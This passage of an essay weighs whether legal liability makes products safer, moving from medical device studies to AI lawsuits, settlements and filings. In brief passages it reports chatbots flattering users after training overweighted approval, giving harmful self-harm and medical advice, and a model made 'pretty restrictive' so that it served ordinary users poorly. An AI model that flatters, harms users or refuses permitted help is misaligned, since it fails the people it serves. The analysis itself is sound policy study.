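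Liability can make someone more careful only if they control the risk. The plants could modify their equipment, and the drillers could maintain their wells. An aircraft maker could do almost nothing about a plane it had sold 20 years earlier, which is why moving the loss to owners and pilots reduced accidents. AI developers often share control of the risk with deployers. A hospital, for example, decides whether a doctor reviews a model's advice before a patient sees it.

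Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care. Most American doctors carry malpractice insurance, which pays most awards, and its price usually depends more on a doctor's specialty and location than on their record. A careless surgeon may pay about as much as a careful one nearby. The companies that issued the Texas bonds also covered drillers' losses, but they charged drillers with poor records more.

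## Whether liability makes products safer or keeps them off the market

Economists have studied research budgets, patents and applications to sell new products as well as accident records, because accident records alone can't show whether a company that feared lawsuits made its product safer, withdrew it or never launched it. Much of this evidence comes from medical devices, because their makers face many lawsuits and must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling any but the least risky devices.

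### The chilling effect

Critics of American product liability argue that it has a chilling effect, with companies giving up useful new products for fear of lawsuits. In an influential 1990 book, Michael Porter called product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) notes that a number of legal scholars agree.

The economist Kip Viscusi gives the example of the Copper-7, a contraceptive device made by G. D. Searle. In one year the company spent $1.5 million defending against four lawsuits over the device. It won them all, but the device brought in only $11 million a year, so Searle stopped selling it.

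Courts may also be harder on new products than old ones. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, describe an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, adds that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike novel technologies, though such industries may also cause more unforeseen injuries.

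The usual answer to the chilling-effect argument is that liability makes dangerous old products less profitable too. In a simple model from *Punishing Robots*, a technology earns a profit *b* before liability costs and has a probability *r* of injuring someone, which would cost the company *H*. The company's gain from replacing an old technology (o) with a new one (n) is

(*b*ₙ − *b*ₒ) + (*r*ₒ − *r*ₙ)*H*

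The more a company would gain by switching to a new technology, the more effort it puts into developing it. Suppose its existing product earns $50 million and has a 20% chance of causing an injury for which the company, if liable, would pay $100 million. A safer replacement would earn $45 million and have a 10% chance of causing the injury. Switching would lose the company $5 million without liability but gain it $5 million on average with liability. A riskier replacement that earns $60 million and has a 40% chance of causing the injury would be worth developing without liability, but with liability, switching to it would lose the company $10 million on average.

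Liability can therefore encourage some new products and discourage others. A more capable AI model may be more profitable and more dangerous than its predecessor. Liability could delay the new model's release and give the developer a reason to make the existing one safer.

### Research budgets and device patents

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers' liability costs, measured by what they paid for insurance, with their research spending in the early 1980s. They estimated that liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15% when liability costs were average, but lowered it when they were very high.

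The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production processes. Viscusi and Moore suggest this is because design defects were becoming more important in court. In the Bestfoods study, companies did change their production processes in response to liability, but there the harm came from the plants themselves.

The 15% figure is weak evidence of cause and effect. Companies that do a lot of research launch more new products, and if new products attract more claims, these companies will also pay more for insurance. Viscusi later acknowledged that causality was hard to sort out. He also pointed out that extra research is not always worth its cost, because customers may not want to pay for the safety improvements.

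He is particularly critical of very large punitive damages. By 2008 American courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million, and he argues that the size and unpredictability of such awards discourage research on new products. This is a problem for Weil's proposal to use punitive damages to make AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. Weil could reply that his proposal is meant to discourage some dangerous products, but a company can respond properly only if it can roughly predict what each product will cost it.

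Galasso and Luo's 2017 study of malpractice law provides better evidence, because it compared American states that changed their laws with states that did not. Galasso and Luo report that medical device patents fell by 15% on average after a state introduced a damage cap. The fall was largest in the fields where malpractice claims were most likely. The number of patents of the highest and lowest quality did not seem to change.

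The caps protected doctors rather than device makers. The likely explanation is that doctors with less to fear from a lawsuit were less interested in monitors, diagnostic tools and other devices that help them avoid mistakes. The evidence is mixed on whether caps made doctors less careful, but the caps may still have changed what doctors wanted to buy.

Liability for hospitals and other deployers could likewise create demand for safer AI. But a deployer worried about a chatbot can buy a filter or an auditing tool from another company, just as a doctor worried about an operation can buy a better monitor. Safety products would then improve without developers changing how they train their models.

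### What manufacturers told researchers

In *Designing safer products*, Eads and Reuter (1983) studied how manufacturers responded to changing pressure to make their products safer. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, says it drew on interviews with product safety officials at major manufacturers and on legal and academic research.

Such officials know about design decisions that never appear in a patent or a court file, but their answers may be biased. A safety department seems more important if lawsuits are a serious threat, and a company that wants weaker liability laws has a reason to blame lawsuits for products it would have cancelled anyway.

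A later RAND study, *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (Garber, 1993), found that liability had both of the predicted effects. It encouraged companies to invest in safer designs for medical devices, but it also led them to withdraw products that the medical community generally considered beneficial. The study drew on interviews at three major drug companies, simulations and other evidence. Garber stresses that these effects depend on what managers believe about the likelihood and consequences of lawsuits. An AI developer may therefore withdraw a useful feature if its managers greatly overestimate the danger of lawsuits, or do nothing if they dismiss it.

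Companies also complained that liability was unpredictable. The steering committee for a National Academy Press study recognised early on that this was often a major problem. But the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) found no factual basis for the more extreme claims that lawsuits reduce research.

### Device makers in court

The largest study of what happens after people sue is Galasso and Luo (2026), first released in 2024. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and recorded when each firm applied to the FDA to sell a new product in each category. They compared these dates with those of the largest product lawsuits, in which one federal court handles the early stages of many similar claims. The data include 37 of these lawsuits, with 215,483 claims against 16 of the firms.

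In the categories where firms were sued at some point, a firm had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a year without litigation. During litigation, this chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or 40%. Litigation typically lasted about seven years, and filings returned to their earlier level from about the second year after it ended.

The effect was fairly narrow. Other firms selling the same kind of device also filed fewer applications, but the drop was only about 6 percentage points. The defendants did not file fewer applications in other categories, even closely related ones. They also did not patent less, so they seem to have kept inventing while they held back new products. These findings count against the claim that lawsuits discourage innovation throughout an industry, although seven years is a long time for patients to wait for a better implant.

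Lawsuits may not have caused the whole fall. News of injuries, for example, can lead to lawsuits and also make doctors less willing to try a new device. When Galasso and Luo controlled for how each firm's business in very narrow groups of related devices changed over time, the estimated fall shrank to about 10 percentage points and became less certain. They therefore looked for cases where the risk of a lawsuit changed for reasons unrelated to device quality.

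Medical device manufacturers have to report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports, and lawyers search them for potential cases. But between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers in about 100 product categories submit summaries of many problems to a separate system that it did not make public. This system received 5.8 million reports and ended a few months after journalists revealed it. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made litigation more likely but hidden ones did not. Two devices with the same number of problems could therefore face different risks of a lawsuit if more of one device's problems were public.

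The other was a Supreme Court ruling, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which exempted devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from state liability claims over what the agency had reviewed, usually including the design. This is called preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Devices that had gone through a lighter review remained open to such claims. Litigation over the exempt devices fell relative to litigation over risky devices that had gone through the lighter review. The litigation that continued no longer seemed to reduce new applications, though this estimate is imprecise. Perhaps this was because it concerned manufacturing faults rather than designs.

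Galasso and Luo also used both changes to estimate how much the lawsuits themselves reduced applications. The estimates confirm that applications fell, but they imply a fall of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. They are therefore evidence that the lawsuits reduced applications, but not of how much.

The *Riegel* ruling also affected products that nobody had sued over. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk device categories relative to low-risk ones. Companies therefore seem to have avoided some risky devices when they could be held liable for them. This could have deprived patients of useful treatments or protected them from dangerous ones, and the number of approvals doesn't show which.

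### Were the new devices safer?

Galasso and Luo measured safety by how many of the problem reports about new devices involved injury or death, and by how often firms applied for patents on safety technology. A patent counted as safety-related if its title or summary contained words such as "safe", "error" or "failure". The table shows how these measures differed from the period before litigation.

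| Measure | During litigation | After litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports on new devices that involved injury or death | 21 percentage points lower | 47 percentage points lower |
| Chance of filing a safety patent in a given technology and year | 3 percentage points higher | No clear change |
| Safety patents as a share of all patents | 1.7 percentage points higher | No clear change |

The first measure has a serious weakness, because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device. The share of reports involving injury or death could have fallen because devices became safer, because people reported more minor problems, or because doctors stopped using the devices on their sickest patients. The total number of injuries and deaths also fell, which makes increased reporting of minor problems a less likely explanation, but doctors may have used the devices less. The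 47-point fall is also hard to take literally, since only about 36% of all reports in the public database involved injury or death.

Even a real improvement would not prove that firms designed better devices. They launched fewer products during litigation and may have held back the most dangerous ones, which would make the rest safer on average. The patents provide some evidence against this explanation, since firms shifted their research towards safety while they were in court. The share of their device patents related to safety rose by 1.7 percentage points, which is substantial given that the overall share was only about 7%. The patent finding is also the closest to careful training, because it concerns developing safer technology rather than deciding what to sell.

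It is less clear that the threat of damages caused the shift. Lawsuits also produce publicity, and doctors might have demanded safer devices even if nobody could claim damages. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that customers and safety regulators already push many companies to make safe products, so liability may add little. Their argument is weaker for AI, because developers face far less safety regulation than heart valve makers and, as Weil argues, bystanders lack the influence that customers have.

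### Why a company may not fix a product during a lawsuit

Device makers' applications fell quickly and stayed low until the litigation was over, however long it took. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies were often waiting for it to end. If they had only needed time to develop safer products, their applications should have recovered before the longest litigations ended.

A company may wait to redesign a device during a lawsuit because the injured person's lawyers may present the change as evidence that the original was defective. States differ on whether courts allow such evidence, but lawyers may be able to use the change in other ways. Legal advisers therefore tell companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that this was a real worry. A company may also wait because the trial could clarify what courts and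 regulators will require of the next version.

Suppose a company faces $1 billion in existing claims. A redesign would prevent $30 million in future claims, but it would also raise the chance of losing the existing ones by 5 percentage points, which adds an expected cost of $50 million. The company would do better to wait, even if the redesign itself cost nothing. If the redesign would prevent $80 million in future claims, the company should make it immediately.

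AI developers probably have more reason to act quickly than the maker of an implant that is already inside a patient, because they can still retrain their models. Millions of people may remain exposed to a known fault if a developer doesn't fix it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives developers another reason, because they can be liable for failing to provide a safety update.

A developer that still worries about seeming to admit a fault could include the fix in its next general release. The injured person's lawyers would then find it harder to single out the fix among the other changes, but so would a researcher studying whether the lawsuit had changed how the developer trains its models.

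### When a supplier stops selling

Liability can also drive away a company that supplies only a small part of a product. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons discovered that the implants could break apart and damage bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied one of the materials.

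DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over implants that each contained about five cents' worth of its material. It had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants sued the companies that had supplied the silicone.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

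*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits over jaw and breast implants. An earlier version of the paper (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that implant patents fell by 36% compared with patents on other medical devices. This figure excludes jaw and breast implants, so it measures the fall in products that had not caused the lawsuits. Suppliers of implant materials patented new materials as before, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

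Two findings suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause of the fall in patents, though patients might also have lost confidence in implants, or implant makers might have feared lawsuits of their own. Hospitals did not perform noticeably fewer implant procedures, and patents by American firms fell more than patents by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. The fall affected valuable patents as well as minor ones, so it did not only remove poor ideas.

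In 1998 Congress protected companies that supply materials for medical implants from most liability claims, unless they helped design or make the implant. The number of implant patents recovered within about four or five years, but the law may not have been the only cause, because device makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better protection by contract. Galasso and Luo estimate that patients and companies had lost at least $4.1 billion a year because of devices that never reached the market, but the estimate does not fully account for injuries those devices might have caused.

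Liability for AI developers could have a similar effect on the companies that build on their models. Galasso and Luo think this effect is most likely where a large supplier serves many markets, its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the risks are too uncertain to divide by contract. They mention AI as a field where it might happen. A developer that sells a small medical company access to its model fits the description quite well. The developer might earn a few thousand dollars a year from the company but face enormous claims if a patient died.

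Unlike DuPont, which could do little to make a jaw implant safer, an AI developer can train its model to give better medical advice. Medicine may also be a much larger market for AI developers than implants were for DuPont, which would give them a reason to stay and charge more, as in Tsoy's model. No study has yet tested whether developers facing liability more often stay or withdraw. If a leading developer refused to supply a medical start-up, the start-up could build on an open-weight model instead, and its patients might get worse advice than before.

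## What AI companies changed after they were sued

AI companies have faced legal claims over injuries, copied books and false statements for only a few years, so the evidence still consists of individual cases. In several cases, the company changed its product or its training within weeks or months of a claim. But most claims came at the same time as newspaper stories, questions from regulators and hearings in Congress, any of which could have prompted the changes.

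### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google.

| Date | Claim or ruling | What the company did | Kind of response |
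|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announces changes to its models for under-18s, a pop-up with a suicide helpline and a reminder after an hour of use | Training (by its own description) and product |
| 12 December 2024 | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier | Announces a separate, more cautious model for teenagers and new filters | Training (by its own description) and product |
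| 21 May 2025 | The judge lets most of Garcia's claims go ahead | Continues to defend the case | Legal defence |
| 29 October 2025 | More families had sued in September | Announces that under-18s will lose open-ended chat by 25 November | Withdrawal |
| January 2026 | None | Agrees to settle with Garcia and other families | Legal defence |

Within two months of a lawsuit, the company had a more cautious model for teenagers, but it did not explain how it had made the model more cautious. The change may reflect more careful training, if the company fine-tuned the model on new examples. It could also have given the existing model a stricter system prompt, which involves no training.

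Character Technologies announced changes on the day Garcia sued, so the lawsuit can't have prompted them unless the company knew a claim was coming. The company said it had been expanding its safety work for the previous six months, a period that began after Sewell's death.

The May 2025 ruling is more useful for isolating the effect of liability, because it made damages more likely without bringing news of another death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge rejected, for that stage of the case only, the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech. The company made its largest change five months later, but by then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had demanded information from seven chatbot companies, and Garcia had testified in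 the Senate. Two senators also introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before the company announced its own restriction.

Character Technologies attributed that restriction to news reports and questions from regulators, and didn't mention lawsuits. That omission is only weak evidence that the lawsuits had no influence, because a company being sued has good reason not to link a safety change to the claims against it. The company also had fairly little business to lose from the restriction, since fewer than a tenth of the app's users had said they were under 18.

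### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents claim defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model to one week to launch before a Google product. If that allegation reached a jury, the jury would have to judge how carefully OpenAI prepared the model, as well as whether the app lacked a filter.

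On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safety training could become less effective during long conversations. The company then made several changes.

| Date | OpenAI's response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Starts to send some conversations with distressed users to a slower model that reasons before it answers | Product |
| 29 September 2025 | Lets parents link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive alerts about possible self-harm | Product |
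| 3 October 2025 | Releases a version of GPT-5 that it has trained to respond better to distressed users | Training |
| 25 November 2025 | Denies in court that ChatGPT caused Adam's death | Legal defence |
| 20 January 2026 | Begins to estimate users' ages and restrict content for those who are probably under 18 | Product |
| 13 February 2026 | Removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Withdrawal |

OpenAI described the October retraining in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to write down what a good answer looks like in different situations, and trained the model to give such answers. It then tested the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations.

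| Subject of the conversation | Satisfactory answers, previous GPT-5 | Satisfactory answers, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

This is the clearest example of a developer changing its training after a lawsuit over an injury, because OpenAI compared two versions of a model instead of two versions of the app. The share of unsatisfactory answers about self-harm fell from 23% to 9%, and OpenAI estimated that such answers became about 65% rarer in real use. The change could affect many people, since OpenAI found signs of possible suicidal planning among 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, or about 1.2 million people.

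The size of the improvement is less certain, because OpenAI tested the model against the same definitions of a good answer that it had used in training. Also, clinicians who independently graded answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Some of this work had also begun before the Raines sued. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI reported that it gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A company could hardly recruit 170 clinicians, agree on definitions and retrain a model in the five and a half weeks between the lawsuit and the October release. The lawsuit may have made OpenAI finish sooner or do more, but it probably wasn't why OpenAI began the project.

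The evidence that lawsuits had some influence is stronger for the product changes. The Raines asked the court to order age verification and parental controls, among other things. OpenAI introduced parental controls within five weeks of the lawsuit and a form of age checking within five months, but it did not make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about methods of suicide, as the Raines had also requested. OpenAI may also have had other reasons for the changes it made, since parents' groups and politicians were asking for similar protections and many other online services already had parental controls.

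OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Raine case and many later claims centred on GPT-4o, so removing it may also have reduced OpenAI's future liability. However, the removal would have made commercial sense anyway.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He promised to relax the restrictions. His statement gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that developers under threat of liability will make their models less helpful.

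Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that Adam had shown signs of suicide risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

The argument about the 100 messages shows how negligence law could make training worse. Messages with a helpline number are easy to count in court. If they persuade juries that a developer was careful, the developer has a reason to train its model to produce more of them, even if a different reply would do more for the person in distress.

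### The lawsuits of 2026

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). A court order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raines' claim and one by First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. Her son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

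The son's estate is suing too. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that in April 2026 the judge denied OpenAI's request to halt this federal case, doubting that the mother's case would settle every issue. Weil's argument for liability begins with bystanders like the mother, who was harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot.

Other claims are closer to the drain-cleaning example. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs' arteries. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by the parents of a woman who died after the chatbot allegedly made a plan for her to reduce her anti-seizure medicine. OpenAI could reduce both risks by training its models on better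 medical answers.

State governments have also begun to sue, starting with Florida, which filed a complaint against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, personally liable. By then OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits. Putting Altman's own money at risk could partly answer the objection that managers treat damages as somebody else's problem, provided that Florida wins and OpenAI is not allowed to pay for him.

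Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. With five private claims, that made 13 new complaints against the company in two days. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes them in detail. One of the private claims concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the people suing OpenAI.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. They say it released one model after another without enough safety testing and broke a promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents, after the Hugging Face incident. This claim concerns conduct before release, which lawsuits over chatbot injuries address only indirectly.

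A developer that can be sued over false safety promises can reduce its liability by making its product as safe as it promised or by promising less. Suppose OpenAI would have to spend $500 million on extra testing to make its public statements accurate, but could remove them from its website for almost nothing. If the states could sue only over the statements, OpenAI would have no legal reason to pay for the testing once it removed them, although it would lose some customers' trust.

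Similarly, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that a developer speaking openly about the dangers of its models creates evidence that it could foresee them. They expect companies' lawyers to push for less candour. They also give the opposing view, that a developer can use its warnings to show how seriously it took the risks. Courts could encourage candour by treating a warning as evidence of care when the developer acted on it, and as evidence of carelessness only when it did not.

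These lawsuits came too late to explain the changes OpenAI made in 2025. But they raise the amount it can expect to pay, so if liability affects training, some effect should appear in the models it trains from now on.

### Pirated books and licensed songs

Copyright claims concern training more directly than injury claims do, because copying a work to train a model may itself break the law. In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

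On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library, and he sent that part of the case to trial.

The law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 482,000 works covered by the eventual settlement, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a work, days after raising $13 billion from investors. VandeHei and Allen call it the largest copyright settlement in history.

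In the settlement, Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to destroy or retrain any model. The settlement covers only past conduct and does not license future training.

Anthropic made the most informative change before anyone sued. According to Alsup's ruling, it became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and in early 2024 it began buying and scanning books at a cost of many millions of dollars. This is direct evidence that the prospect of liability changed how a developer obtained its training data. Publicity is an unlikely explanation because the public didn't yet know about the pirated library.

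Buying and scanning books instead of using pirated copies made Anthropic's training lawful, but it did not make the model any safer, because a model learns the same things from either copy. The case shows that liability can affect developers' decisions about training data, but it is not evidence that liability will lead them to spend more on reducing the harm their models do.

Liability probably worked well here for reasons that don't apply to most safety work. Downloading a file leaves a record, and a court can match the file to its author. The law sets damages for each work, so authors don't have to prove what they lost. By contrast, an injured user would have to show that a poor choice of training data led to a specific harmful answer. Anthropic also had a lawful alternative that cost far less per book than the settlement, but nobody sells a training method that reliably prevents dangerous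 medical advice.

Other disputes have affected both models and the products around them. The main responses are:

- **Anthropic and music publishers.** The publishers sued in October 2023 over about 500 songs. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep the safeguards that stop its Claude chatbot from reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. This was mainly a change to the product.
- **Udio.** In October 2025 this maker of AI-generated music settled with Universal Music and agreed to build a service on licensed songs. It immediately stopped users from downloading the music they had made. The new service involves a change to training, while the download ban changed the product.
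- **Suno.** Its competitor settled with Warner Music in November 2025 and promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. This was a commitment to train new models and withdraw the old ones.

The two AI music companies promised larger changes to training than Anthropic did, perhaps because they depend on the goodwill of a few record companies that own much of the music they need. Their settlements were also business deals that gave them access to valuable data.

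The law is still unsettled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same federal district ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had unlawfully stored song lyrics in their weights. If higher courts agree with the Munich court, developers will have a reason to train models that memorise less, as well as to filter the models' output.

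Music publishers have sued Anthropic a second time, over songs it allegedly took from pirate sites. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* quotes the publishers' view that this will be among the largest copyright cases of its kind. Such claims can't change how Anthropic obtained past data, but large awards would make other developers more careful about new data.

Some developers also publish more about their training data than they used to. This is poor evidence that lawsuits caused the change, because the EU's AI Act and a California law began to require summaries of training data at around the same time. Liability gives developers a reason to reveal as little as possible, since authors can search a detailed list for their own books.

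### When OpenAI's efforts helped it win

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court directly considered whether a developer had taken enough care. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could make mistakes, the journalist had quickly discovered that the statement was false, and Walters had suffered no loss. The court also found no evidence of negligence. OpenAI had presented unchallenged evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters hadn't shown what a more careful developer would have done. The court refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligent in itself, because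 this would amount to strict liability.

The decision rewards effort to reduce errors, which could encourage other developers to match OpenAI. It gives OpenAI, which was already ahead, much less reason to improve. Like doctors whom courts judge by common practice, a developer may be safe from claims once it does slightly better than its competitors. The warnings also helped OpenAI, and they cost far less than a more accurate model. But the decision comes from a trial court, and the court's other reasons would probably have been enough for OpenAI to win.

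OpenAI dealt with some other complaints by changing the product. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. In December 2024 the news site Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to produce his name or the names of several other people. Companies that used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still get answers containing the names.

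This is an unusually clear example of a legal threat leading to a filter. The filter also blocked true statements about Hood and anyone else with the same name.

### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded American companies have to describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue them for leaving out something important, so they have good reason to list every risk their lawyers can think of. Microsoft has warned in its annual reports for years that its AI could expose it to liability, but these warnings do not show how much its managers worry about it. Specific facts about claims and insurance are more informative.

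On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares on an American stock exchange. In it, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic also warns that a severe incident could make it liable to customers and the public, and that even the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

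Anthropic has already had a smaller version of this problem, as its insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Insurance Business' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). The gap is bad for its investors but good for deterrence. Insurance Business also reports that Anthropic has promised to cover some customers' losses without limit. Like Microsoft's promise to its customers, this gives the company a reason to prevent those losses.

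Anthropic can pay for large accidents. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it has about $131 billion on hand. In the earlier testing example, a developer needed $5 billion before strict liability gave it a reason to test, and Anthropic has over 25 times that. But it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so victims of a disaster might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

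According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also warns investors in its S-1 that it may postpone, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, and that it could lose customers as a result. This warning makes it harder for investors to complain later that the company sacrificed profit for safety. But Anthropic might delay a dangerous model even if nobody could sue, because it is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects. The warning therefore doesn't show that liability causes the delays.

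### Liability or bad publicity?

Developers have also changed their models after bad publicity, without being sued over the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. Users mocked it online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company later explained that it had given too much weight to users' approval when training the model, and promised to test future models for excessive flattery.

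Meta made a similar change a few months later. On 14 August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and a senator opened an investigation the next day. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training its AI systems not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide or romance. Meta was already facing many lawsuits over its social networks, so managers may have feared that chatbots would bring more.

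These cases show that publicity and political pressure can be enough to change training, but lawsuits often create that publicity, since reporters can quote chat logs and internal messages from court papers. The Raines' complaint made public what ChatGPT had written to their son. Even if OpenAI then acted only to protect its reputation, it might not have had to without the lawsuit. For a government deciding whether to allow such claims, this effect counts as a benefit of liability, though a smaller one if journalists or regulators could uncover the same facts another way.

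Comparing American states, as in the studies of pollution and medical malpractice, would not work well here. Developers usually offer the same model everywhere, so a ruling in Florida affects users in Ohio too.

Researchers could instead compare different harms, since negligence law covers physical injuries much better than financial losses. Suppose dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice had received similar press coverage, and researchers put the same medical and tax questions to versions of a model from before and after the first medical lawsuits. If harmful medical answers fell from 20% to 8% and harmful tax answers fell from 20% to 15%, the medical drop would be 7 percentage points larger, and that difference could be an effect of liability.

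To isolate changes to training, researchers would have to test the models through the programming interface, without the consumer app's filters and system prompts. They would also have to start with models released before October 2026, because the lawsuits that states filed that month also cover tax advice. The main weakness of such a test is that a developer's staff may work harder to prevent deaths than financial losses even if nobody can sue over either.

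Researchers could also study legal news that contains no new information about harm. For example, a ruling on whether a chatbot is a product changes how much its developer can expect to pay, but not what the public knows about the chatbot's dangers. If developers started safety projects soon after such rulings, but not after equally prominent stories without legal consequences, liability would be a better explanation than publicity. A single ruling, such as the one against Character Technologies, is too little evidence, but the many pending cases should produce more.

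Companies' internal records would be the best evidence, since they show when a project began, what it cost and what reasons managers gave. Researchers normally can't see these records, but courts can order companies to produce them. The public learned of Anthropic's legal worries about pirated books through the *Bartz* case. The lawsuits over chatbot injuries could produce similar evidence about safety training if the companies don't settle before trial.

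## What the fights over SB 1047 and later liability bills reveal

AI companies seldom explain in public how a liability rule would affect their work, but they have to say something when a legislature is writing one. California's SB 1047 led to an unusually full exchange of letters. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

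### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. A company that fine-tuned such a model counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would only have risen with inflation.

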